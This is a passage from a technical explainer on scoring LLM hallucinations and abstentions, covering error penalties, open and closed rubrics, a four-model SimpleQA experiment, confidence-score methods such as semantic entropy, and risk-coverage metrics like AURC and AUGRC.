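All three alternatives rank GPT-5-mini first, but its lead looks fairly small under the F-score and c@1. Neither can fall below zero, however many errors a model makes, and both equal accuracy for a model that never abstains.

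In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, which model ranks higher depends on the scoring formula. GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.4% versus 35.0%) but a lower net score (−22.6% versus −7.2%), because it answered nearly everything and got 60.8% of the questions wrong. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had almost the same F-score (8.6% and 8.2%), although GPT-4o mini got 90.5% of the questions wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 19.6%.

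*Towards Lightweight Reliability* (Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) still uses the F-score to show that its method helps models balance recall, errors and abstention. A higher F-score there could come with either more or fewer errors, so the separate counts are worth checking. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as the measure without a loophole, though someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

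### Telling the model what an error costs

Evaluators have usually applied these penalties when scoring, without telling the model. A student who didn't know whether wrong answers lost marks would have to guess how cautious to be, and could fairly complain. Kalai and colleagues call this hidden scoring a closed rubric. With an open rubric, the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. For net score, the prompt might include the rule that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

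OpenAI's preprint argues for stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt because the harm of an error varies. A made-up capacity limit for a lift, for example, does more damage than a made-up meaning for an acronym. The preprint cites a version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, which ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. If the penalty is hidden, a model can lose to a bolder or more timid rival simply because the tester had a different penalty in mind. If the prompt states the penalty, one model could in principle be best at every setting by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the threshold set by that penalty. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing correct and wrong answers across thresholds,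 without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

OpenAI credits Wu and colleagues with having already tried putting penalties in the prompt in 2025. It adds a proposal to do the same in mainstream tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. OpenAI argues that a few extra tests of uncertainty won't be enough while the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses.

### The four-model experiment

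In "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations", Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would change which techniques look worth adopting. In February 2026 they gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The README for their code lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it isn't certain which version they ran. They used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the experiment is a poor guide to which model is best.

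The technique was a simple consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. If they don't, it responds "I don't know". The check assumes that the model will repeat facts it has learned, while made-up answers will often differ. The unaided score is the average over the same two answers, which makes the comparison more precise.

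With the closed rubric, the prompt contained only the question, so the answers couldn't depend on the penalty. The team collected them once and rescored them for each value of $L$. With the open rubric, the prompt included the credit for abstaining, and the team asked every question again at each threshold. The thresholds were 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Each cell below gives the score without the check and then with it.

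| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for all four models, but it also reduced their errors. The share of questions answered wrongly is the gap between the two closed scores. It fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the four models.

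With open rubrics, the check raised the score of every model at every penalty, including 3 and 9. All the differences in the table are statistically significant, even the one-point gains.

But the closed column for $L=1$ shows that a penalty made the check worthwhile whether or not the prompt mentioned it. Openness makes the decisive difference only at $L=0$, where the team used a different check. There the model was told that abstaining earns nothing, so it picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The gains of one or two points at $L=0$ therefore come from choosing between answers. Withholding them would have lowered accuracy there too, for the reason given by Observation 1. The experiment shows that a system can do well on both kinds of test if it is told which one it is taking, but it doesn't show that withholding answers stops lowering accuracy.

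Stating the penalty also raised scores without any check. At $L=1$, Grok 4's unaided score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 gained most from being told that errors carried no penalty. It had been declining to answer about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to guess.

With the closed rubric, the unaided models' scores work out to roughly −0.1 at $L=3$ and −1.8 at $L=9$ for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.5 and −2.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, −0.8 and −3.5 for GPT-5, and −0.9 and −3.7 for Grok 4. The closed-rubric prompts didn't state the penalty, so the open-rubric results are more informative. All four unaided models scored below zero at both penalties with the open rubric too. Even when the prompt offered 75% credit for abstaining, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, so they would have scored higher by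 declining every question.

### How well models follow a stated penalty

The four models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so they were taking the rubric into account, but they still didn't abstain enough. In other experiments, models also respond to stated stakes, though not in the way they should under the formula.

*I-CALM* varied the scoring rule announced to GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. At first, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only when the model was more than 70% sure. Under this rule, 41.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 raised that threshold to more than 99%, but 42.5% of the answers it gave were still wrong.

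Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a much larger effect, cutting the share of wrong answers to 28.5%. But no answer could earn more than 1 point, so the best strategy was to decline every question. GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the correct answers it had available. It seems to use the payoffs, especially the reward for abstaining, as a cue for how careful to be rather than calculate the threshold. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will respond equally to the two forms of scoring, even if they are mathematically equivalent. Kalai and colleagues did find similar performance with either wording, but their test was small.

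Models can also be too cautious. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of 38.6%, which is the threshold for a penalty of about 0.63. When the instructions gave a threshold, it affected the model's choices, but the model's confidence affected them too little. A one-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold, which made the model moderately too cautious.

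A model may therefore score poorly under an open rubric because it lacks knowledge, misjudges its chances or fails to turn a stated penalty into a decision. Comparing its scores across penalties helps identify the cause, since a model whose abstentions barely change between $L=1$ and $L=9$ isn't using the rubric.

### Is the penalty arbitrary?

Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary", and in a sense it is, since no one can say exactly how many correct answers one error should cancel out. But scoring by accuracy alone means a penalty of zero, which is harder to defend than most alternatives. OpenAI concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm and that this isn't practical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. It argues that stating the threshold makes the grading fair even if the number is arbitrary or picked at random,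 since a model can then take it into account when deciding whether to answer.

The choice of penalty matters more for some pairs of models than for others. Any penalty above 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini, so ranking those two doesn't require agreement on an exact figure. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are harder to rank. On the closed rubric, GPT-5 leads until the penalty reaches about 0.9, and at $L=1$ Claude Opus 4.5 is slightly ahead, 0.07 to 0.05. With the penalty stated, GPT-5 leads 0.18 to 0.14 at $L=1$. A single score would make the ranking of that pair look more certain than it is, so it makes more sense to report scores at several penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes the related point that training with a fixed penalty builds in one attitude to risk, although different applications need different levels of reliability.

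High penalties also magnify faults in the test. If a model that knew everything answered every SimpleQA question and was marked wrong on the estimated 3% that are faulty, it would score 0.94 at $L=1$ but only 0.70 at $L=9$. A benchmark needs a very accurate answer key before a penalty of 9 is much use for comparing good models that differ only slightly.

Every version of the penalty also deducts the same for a near miss as for a complete fabrication, and the three grades leave little room for a useful but hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately kept their scheme simple in these respects.

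### Users rarely state one

People don't usually tell a chatbot how much harm a wrong answer would do, so Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to real use. Unlike an open test, a closed one could also measure whether a model works out for itself that a question about a lift's capacity calls for more care than one about an acronym. To score such a test, someone would have to put a number on each kind of harm, a problem that open rubrics avoid.

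Users don't have to state the penalty themselves. OpenAI suggests that developers could put the threshold in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before any user types. A company running a medical helpline could set the threshold at 90%, and one running a brainstorming tool could set it much lower. This only works if models follow the instruction, and the results at $L=3$ and $L=9$ suggest that the models of early 2026 followed it poorly.

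A model could learn to abstain perfectly when a prompt mentions a penalty and still give confident guesses when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt but didn't train any model on open rubrics, so their experiment doesn't show whether better scores on such tests would carry over to ordinary questions.

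## Where a model's confidence score comes from

An answer threshold is only useful if there is some way to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. A confidence score is a number attached to an answer for that purpose. If a tester wants to drop the shakiest fifth of a model's answers, the scores only have to put the answers in the right order, and they can do that even if they are all too high. (Whether 80% really means 80% is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

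The scores come from five main sources:

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Extra cost | Is access to the model's text enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer | A probability for the answer | Almost none | No |
| Stated confidence | A prompt asking how sure the model is | A percentage or similar number | A few words, or a few extra calls | Yes |
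| Repeated answers | Several answers to one question | A measure of agreement | Often five to ten answers, plus comparing them | Yes |
| Self-check | The question and the model's own answer | The probability of "True" | One extra call | Only for a cruder version |
| Activation classifier | Numbers from inside the network | A probability of being correct | Marked answers and training, then little per answer | No |

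### The probability of the answer's words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer's probability is about 0.68.

Each extra token usually lowers the product, so a long correct answer can score worse than a short wrong one. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 per token in this example. A harder problem is that the probability covers only one wording of an answer. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them.

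Multiple-choice questions avoid this because the answer can be a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the probabilities the largest models gave their answers were close to how often those answers were right, on a wide range of tests. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

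OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. After pretraining, the model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct. The match was much worse after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

A model with worse calibration can still rank its answers well, though. Kadavath and colleagues had also found poor calibration in models trained with human feedback, but a single change of temperature largely fixed it on three tests. Temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most likely option, and raising it to 2.5 made them more even. Since one adjustment worked, the models were probably overconfident in a consistent way, and their scores may still have been useful for ranking answers. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical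 Challenge Problems* (2023) also found that GPT-4 was far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Newer studies report conflicting effects of post-training. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models before and after it. The post-trained versions were better calibrated and better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, under all three methods of measuring confidence and across model sizes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined probabilities over meanings instead of wordings. Pretrained models were well calibrated by this measure, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, but post-training could break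 their calibration, as could reasoning step by step before answering. The GPT-4 result therefore isn't a general rule, and a tester has to check each model.

### A confidence the model states

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model for one, such as a percentage added to its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is also generated text and may have little to do with the probabilities the model calculated for its answer. It also tends to track the model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness, as noted in the first section.

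Stated confidence can be far off even in recent models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found this problem in GPT-5-mini when the model rated the emotional intensity of texts, although a statistical correction based on 1,000 labelled examples removed most of the error.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) splits the request into up to three calls. In the first, the model lists the pieces of information it would need to answer the question. In the second, it gives each piece a confidence between 0 and 1. If the average is at least 0.9, a third call asks for an answer based on the pieces the model accepted. Otherwise, the system abstains.

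Şenol tried this on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with eleven models including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models answered 13.1% of the questions wrongly on average. With the new method, they answered 8.9% wrongly and abstained on about 12%. Abstaining on that many questions at random would have cut the wrong answers only to about 11.5%, so the scores were of some use in identifying wrong answers.

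They were crude, however. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage by less than a percentage point, from 94.5% to 93.7%, so the models' average scores must rarely have fallen in that range. Şenol counted 69% of the abstentions at the 0.9 cutoff as losing value, presumably because the model would have answered correctly. Şenol treats the cutoff as a setting to tune rather than a probability.

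### Agreement among repeated answers

Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check treated disagreement as a sign that the model hadn't learned the answer. With more answers, a tester can turn the amount of agreement into a confidence score. The model has to generate the answers with some randomness, because a model that always picks the most likely token would repeat the same answer whether or not it had learned the correct one.

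Working out which answers agree is difficult. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups them by meaning. A language model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

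*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates the idea by asking for the capital of Canada, which is Ottawa. Suppose that a weak model answers that question ten times:

| Meaning | Answers given | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | "Toronto" (three times), "The answer is Toronto" (twice), "It's Toronto" (once) | 0.6 |
| Ottawa | "Ottawa" (twice), "It's Ottawa" (once) | 0.3 |
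| Montreal | "Montreal" (once) | 0.1 |

If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

The entropy is highest, at $\ln 10$ or about 2.30, when all ten answers mean different things. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum, which here gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (no agreement). Treating each wording as a separate answer would have given an entropy of 1.70, which greatly overstates the disagreement. A majority vote would have picked the most common answer, which is wrong, but the entropy at least gives the tester a reason to distrust it.

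This version only counts answers. Farquhar and colleagues' main version also weights them by their word probabilities, but the two performed about equally well. They tested six open models on five sets of questions, sampling ten answers each time. They measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for a self-check and 0.687 for a classifier reading activations. The system sometimes grouped answers wrongly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the system counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged the date as made up.

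Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as sampling one, and it may not improve the confidence score much. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B could solve in at least one of five attempts. They used macro-F1, a score out of 1 that gives equal weight to the problems the model can solve and those it can't. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers 0.78, and semantic entropy over five answers 0.75. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which probably helps less in mathematics, where there are fewer ways to word an answer.

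### The same wrong answer ten times

Now suppose all ten answers are "Toronto". They form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is $-1\times\ln 1=0$, which is the best possible score. Ten answers of "Ottawa" would get the same score.

A more realistic example is a TruthfulQA question in the GPT-4 report. It asks for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer called Elvis whose father was an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the answer is Perkins. A model that associates "Elvis" so strongly with "Presley" could easily give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

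*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. In its tests, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became more so, and therefore made up a growing share of the remaining errors. All four types of detection method in the study detected them poorly. Adding information from a second model's activations helped, because different models often repeat different errors. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy isn't suited to consistent errors learned from the training data.

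In long answers, a model continues from any false claim it has written, so more false claims may follow. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that came straight after another false claim than for the first in a run. A detector that flags claims above a fixed entropy cutoff would therefore miss a larger share of the later ones, which were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones.

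### Asking the model to check its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues also showed models a question and one of their own answers to it, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True", which the tester reads from the token probabilities. Answers that scored above 0.5 were right considerably more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. But the scores were well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples, and without them most scores were close to 0.5. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its answers before asking about one of them also helped.

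In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether a self-check is worth a second call to the model. The study used five small open models, all from early 2025 or before, and two multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which has difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, and TruthfulQA. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token, then judged whether its choice was correct. Phalod compared the self-check with two scores that don't need a second call: that average and the total log-probability, which isn't corrected for length.

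The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Error at 80% coverage is the share of wrong answers among the 80% with the highest scores. (The next section plots this for every level of coverage.)

| Test | Confidence score | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average per token | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.555 |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-check | 0.271 | 0.121 | 0.886 |
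| ARC-Challenge | Total | 0.235 | 0.148 | 0.753 |
| TruthfulQA | Average per token | 0.444 | 0.392 | 0.593 |
| TruthfulQA | Self-check | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA | Total | 0.375 | 0.257 | 0.742 |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check cut the error at 80% coverage from 0.369, the result for the average per token, to 0.271. The average was a very weak baseline. The model got 39.8% of all the questions wrong, so using the average to drop the bottom fifth of its answers removed only about three percentage points of error. The total had a lower error at 80% coverage than the self-check on both tests, and it needed no extra computation. Some of that advantage may come from better answers rather than better ranking, since the total can select a different option from the average, and the self-check only scored options chosen by the average. At 50% coverage on ARC-Challenge, the self-check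 had a lower error than the total.

The gain on TruthfulQA was small, and other models did worse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's self-check ranked its answers worse than the average did on both tests. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so its self-check usually gave wrong answers higher scores than correct ones. For the smaller Qwen model, rewording the prompt alone raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. One likely reason the results differ between the tests is that a model that has learned a misconception will also rate it as correct when checking. Phalod offers a similar explanation but points out that the tests differ in several other ways.

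### A classifier that reads the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. With enough answers marked right or wrong, a small classifier can learn which activation patterns tend to accompany correct answers.

Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version that predicted from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They generated 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the training data included that question 20 times labelled "known" and 10 times labelled "not known". They then retrained the whole model along with a small added output that gave the prediction. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On LAMBADA, a story-completion task, the AUROC was only 0.606 and nearly every prediction was too low. Training on more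 kinds of task, including LAMBADA, raised the LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, averaged each layer's activations over the answer and trained a separate classifier on the result, without changing the model itself. Across six models on MMLU, the average calibration error was 0.17 for the answer's raw probability and 0.07 for the classifier's score. A baseline using kernel regression, a standard smoothing technique, also reached 0.07, so the activations weren't needed to improve calibration this much. They did help with deciding which answers to trust. On a measure of the quality of those decisions, where 1 is perfect, the raw probability scored 0.72, the kernel regression 0.79 and the best activation classifier 0.83.

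The main weakness of trained classifiers is still unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that their activation classifier got worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Classifiers that see only the question need less compute, since the model doesn't have to answer first, but they also have less information. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, one of these scored about 0.71, while the lowest token probability in an actual answer scored 0.76.

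### What an outside evaluator can measure

Reading activations requires the model's weights, so outsiders can only do it with open models such as Qwen3 or with the developer's help. Access to word probabilities depends on what the provider releases. OpenAI later released them for GPT-4 but hadn't when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so the researchers used the version of semantic entropy that only counts answers.

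The team used the method to check 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. A model turned each claim into questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the team measured how well those answers agreed with each other and with the original claim. Sampling whole biographies again wouldn't have worked well, because one version might describe a person's family where another describes their career. The method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

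Someone who can see only a model's text can therefore use repeated answers and stated confidence. They can also ask the model to check its own answer, but a one-word verdict of "True" or "False" only sorts answers into two groups, without ranking those within each group. Asking for the verdict several times and counting how often it is "True" gives a finer score but takes more calls.

None of these text-only scores reliably exposes a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, so the tester still needs a reference answer or outside evidence. Results from hosted models can also be hard to reproduce. Şenol notes that a hosted model's name doesn't necessarily identify a fixed version, so someone who repeats the test on "GPT-5.5" later may be testing a different model.

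## Building and reading a risk-coverage curve

Phalod's results gave the error rate at 80% and 50% coverage, while a risk-coverage curve shows it at every coverage level. The curve plots selective risk (the error rate among the answers given) against coverage as the confidence threshold for answering varies.

### From sorted answers to a curve

To draw a full curve, a tester needs a graded answer and a confidence score for every question. The tester sorts the answers from highest to lowest confidence and sets the threshold to accept only the top answer. The tester records the coverage and selective risk, then lowers the threshold to accept one more answer and records both again, repeating this until all the answers are included.

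Suppose two systems, A and B, answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Ordered from most to least confident, with C for correct and W for wrong, A's answers are C C C C C W C W W W and B's are W C C W C C W C C W.

| Coverage | A's next answer | A's risk so far | B's next answer | B's risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | C | 0 | W | 1 |
| 20% | C | 0 | C | 0.5 |
| 30% | C | 0 | C | 0.333 |
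| 40% | C | 0 | W | 0.5 |
| 50% | C | 0 | C | 0.4 |
| 60% | W | 0.167 | C | 0.333 |
| 70% | C | 0.143 | W | 0.429 |
| 80% | W | 0.25 | C | 0.375 |
| 90% | W | 0.333 | C | 0.333 |
| 100% | W | 0.4 | W | 0.4 |

At 70% coverage, for example, A has answered seven questions and got one wrong, so its risk is 1/7, or 0.143. Both curves end at 0.4 because both systems get four of the ten questions wrong when they answer them all. An accuracy score would show only the last row, at full coverage.

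The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 20 points from every score would leave it unchanged.

The idea is older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk-coverage trade-off, building on Chow's work. They wanted to know which combinations of risk and coverage any learning method could achieve with a given amount of training data. For instance, could a system keep its errors to 2%, and how many inputs would it have to reject to do so? (Their diagram has risk along the bottom, while later ones usually have coverage there.)

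In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the curve to image classifiers that were already trained, varying a confidence threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, they compared two confidence scores for the same classifier. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when the score was the network's highest output, and more than 20% when it was based on how much the output varied across repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off.

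### Reading the curve

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. One is to fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk. A company with enough staff to handle half of its customers' questions needs the system to answer the other half, so it should compare risks at 50% coverage. A's risk there is 0 and B's is 0.4.

The other way to read the curve is to fix the highest acceptable risk and find the most coverage that stays within it. If at most a quarter of the answers can be wrong, A can answer 80% of the questions. B can't answer any, because its risk never falls below a third. Curves from small tests are jagged, so checking the whole curve helps. For example, with a limit of 0.15, A's risk is too high at 60% coverage but acceptable at 70%.

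The curve also gives the average score per question under any error penalty $L$:

$$\text{coverage}\times\bigl(1-(1+L)\times\text{selective risk}\bigr)$$

With a penalty of 3, A and B both score −0.6 if they answer everything. A scores 0.5 if it stops at 50% coverage, while the best B can do is zero, by answering nothing. A does better only because it selects better which answers to withhold.

Confident errors, meaning wrong answers with high confidence scores, appear at the left end of the curve. B's curve starts at a risk of 1 because its most confident answer is wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time and the tester scores confidence by agreement across those answers, that error will sit at the left end, and raising the threshold won't remove it.

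*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides real risk-coverage curves for small open models. Hu asked the models to decide whether each of about 1,400 pieces of content was unsafe, and used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. These models are well behind the models of late 2026, but the differences between them are a good test of how well one can read a curve.

| Selective risk at | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
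|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% coverage | 0.173 | 0.205 | 0.255 | 0.322 |
| 80% coverage | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.209 | 0.290 |
| 50% coverage | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.120 | 0.247 |

Gemma-2-9B is a better choice than Qwen2.5-7B if the model has to decide every case. If human moderators take the half that the model is least sure about, the two perform equally well. Handing over that half cuts Mistral-7B's error rate by more than half, but OLMo-2-7B's by less than a quarter.

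### One number for the whole curve

Comparing dozens of curves by eye is impractical, so researchers often reduce each curve to the area under it (AURC). Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, calculate it as the average of the selective risks at every point on the curve. A's ten risks add up to about 1.29, so its AURC is 0.129. B's is 0.460. Lower is better, but even a perfect ordering, with all six correct answers first, gets 0.113, because coverage above 60% has to include some of the four errors.

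*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that this average estimates the expected risk when coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely. Few people would choose coverage that way. A company that plans to answer at least 80% of questions has little interest in the risk at 10% coverage, but the average gives it the same weight as the risk at 80%.

AURC also reflects both accuracy and discrimination, which is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. If the scores are random, the expected risk is the same at every coverage, so the expected AURC equals the model's overall error rate. A model that gets 90% of questions right but has random confidence scores has an expected AURC of 0.10. That is better than the 0.113 of a model that gets 60% right and ranks its answers perfectly.

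Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three small open models only to answer more accurately. AURC improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, but in many of those the scores had become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Someone looking only at AURC might have concluded that the confidence scores had improved.

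Geifman and colleagues tried to deal with this by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ordering. The result, excess AURC, is zero for a perfect ordering, whatever the model's accuracy. It is 0.017 for A and 0.348 for B. In their example, a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, was wrong on about 29% of images at full coverage and about 6% at half coverage. They subtracted about 0.048, the AURC of a perfect ordering of the same answers.

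The subtraction only partly removes the effect of accuracy, though. On a large test where a model has an error rate of $r$, the AURC of a perfect ordering is about

$$r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Random scores have an expected AURC of $r$, so their excess AURC is about $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. That is 0.31 for a model with a 40% error rate and 0.09 for one with a 10% error rate, even though the scores are equally useless.

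Normalised AURC divides the excess by the gap between a random and a perfect ordering, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) sets out. Some papers report one minus this figure and call it the prediction rejection ratio. A's normalised AURC is 0.06 and B's is 1.21. By this measure B's scores are worse than random, even though they rank a correct answer above a wrong one in half of the possible pairs (12 of 24), as random scores would on average.

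### The weight of an early error

The contradiction comes from B's very first answer. A wrong answer at the top of the list raises the selective risk at every later point, and it raises it most at the start, where there are few other answers to dilute it. *UtilityBench* (2026) gives the exact weight. With $n$ answers, an error in position $j$ adds this much to AURC:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{j}+\frac{1}{j+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

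With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC, and an error in last place adds 0.010. B's first error accounts for almost two-thirds of its AURC of 0.460. If B's top two answers swapped places, its AURC would drop to 0.360, and its scores would appear better than random instead of worse.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this makes AURC a poor way to compare methods. In one of their examples, with 20 predictions, a system with lower accuracy and worse ranking gets a better AURC. They also found a real case on CIFAR-10, a simpler set of images, where one method beat another on both accuracy and ranking but had a worse AURC because a few of its 446 errors were highly confident. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may be especially sensitive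 to labeling mistakes.

Their alternative replaces selective risk with the number of wrong answers given so far divided by *all* the questions, including those the system hasn't answered. They call this generalised risk. After B's first answer, the selective risk is 1 but the generalised risk is only 0.1. The area under the new curve (AUGRC) depends only on accuracy and AUROC, the ranking measure from the previous section:

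$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\times\text{acc}\times(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Here acc is the share of questions the system gets right when it answers all of them. The formula gives 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09 for A and 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 for B.

| Measure | A | B | Random order (expected) | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.958 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.129 | 0.460 | 0.4 | 0.113 |
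| Excess AURC | 0.017 | 0.348 | 0.287 | 0 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.06 | 1.21 | 1 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

(Averaging the ten generalised risks directly gives AUGRC values 0.02 higher in every column, a difference that shrinks as the test gets longer.)

B's AUGRC is the same as that of random scores, which matches its AUROC. Swapping B's top two answers would lower its AUGRC by only 0.01. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. The choice of measure can therefore change which confidence score looks best, at least for image classifiers.

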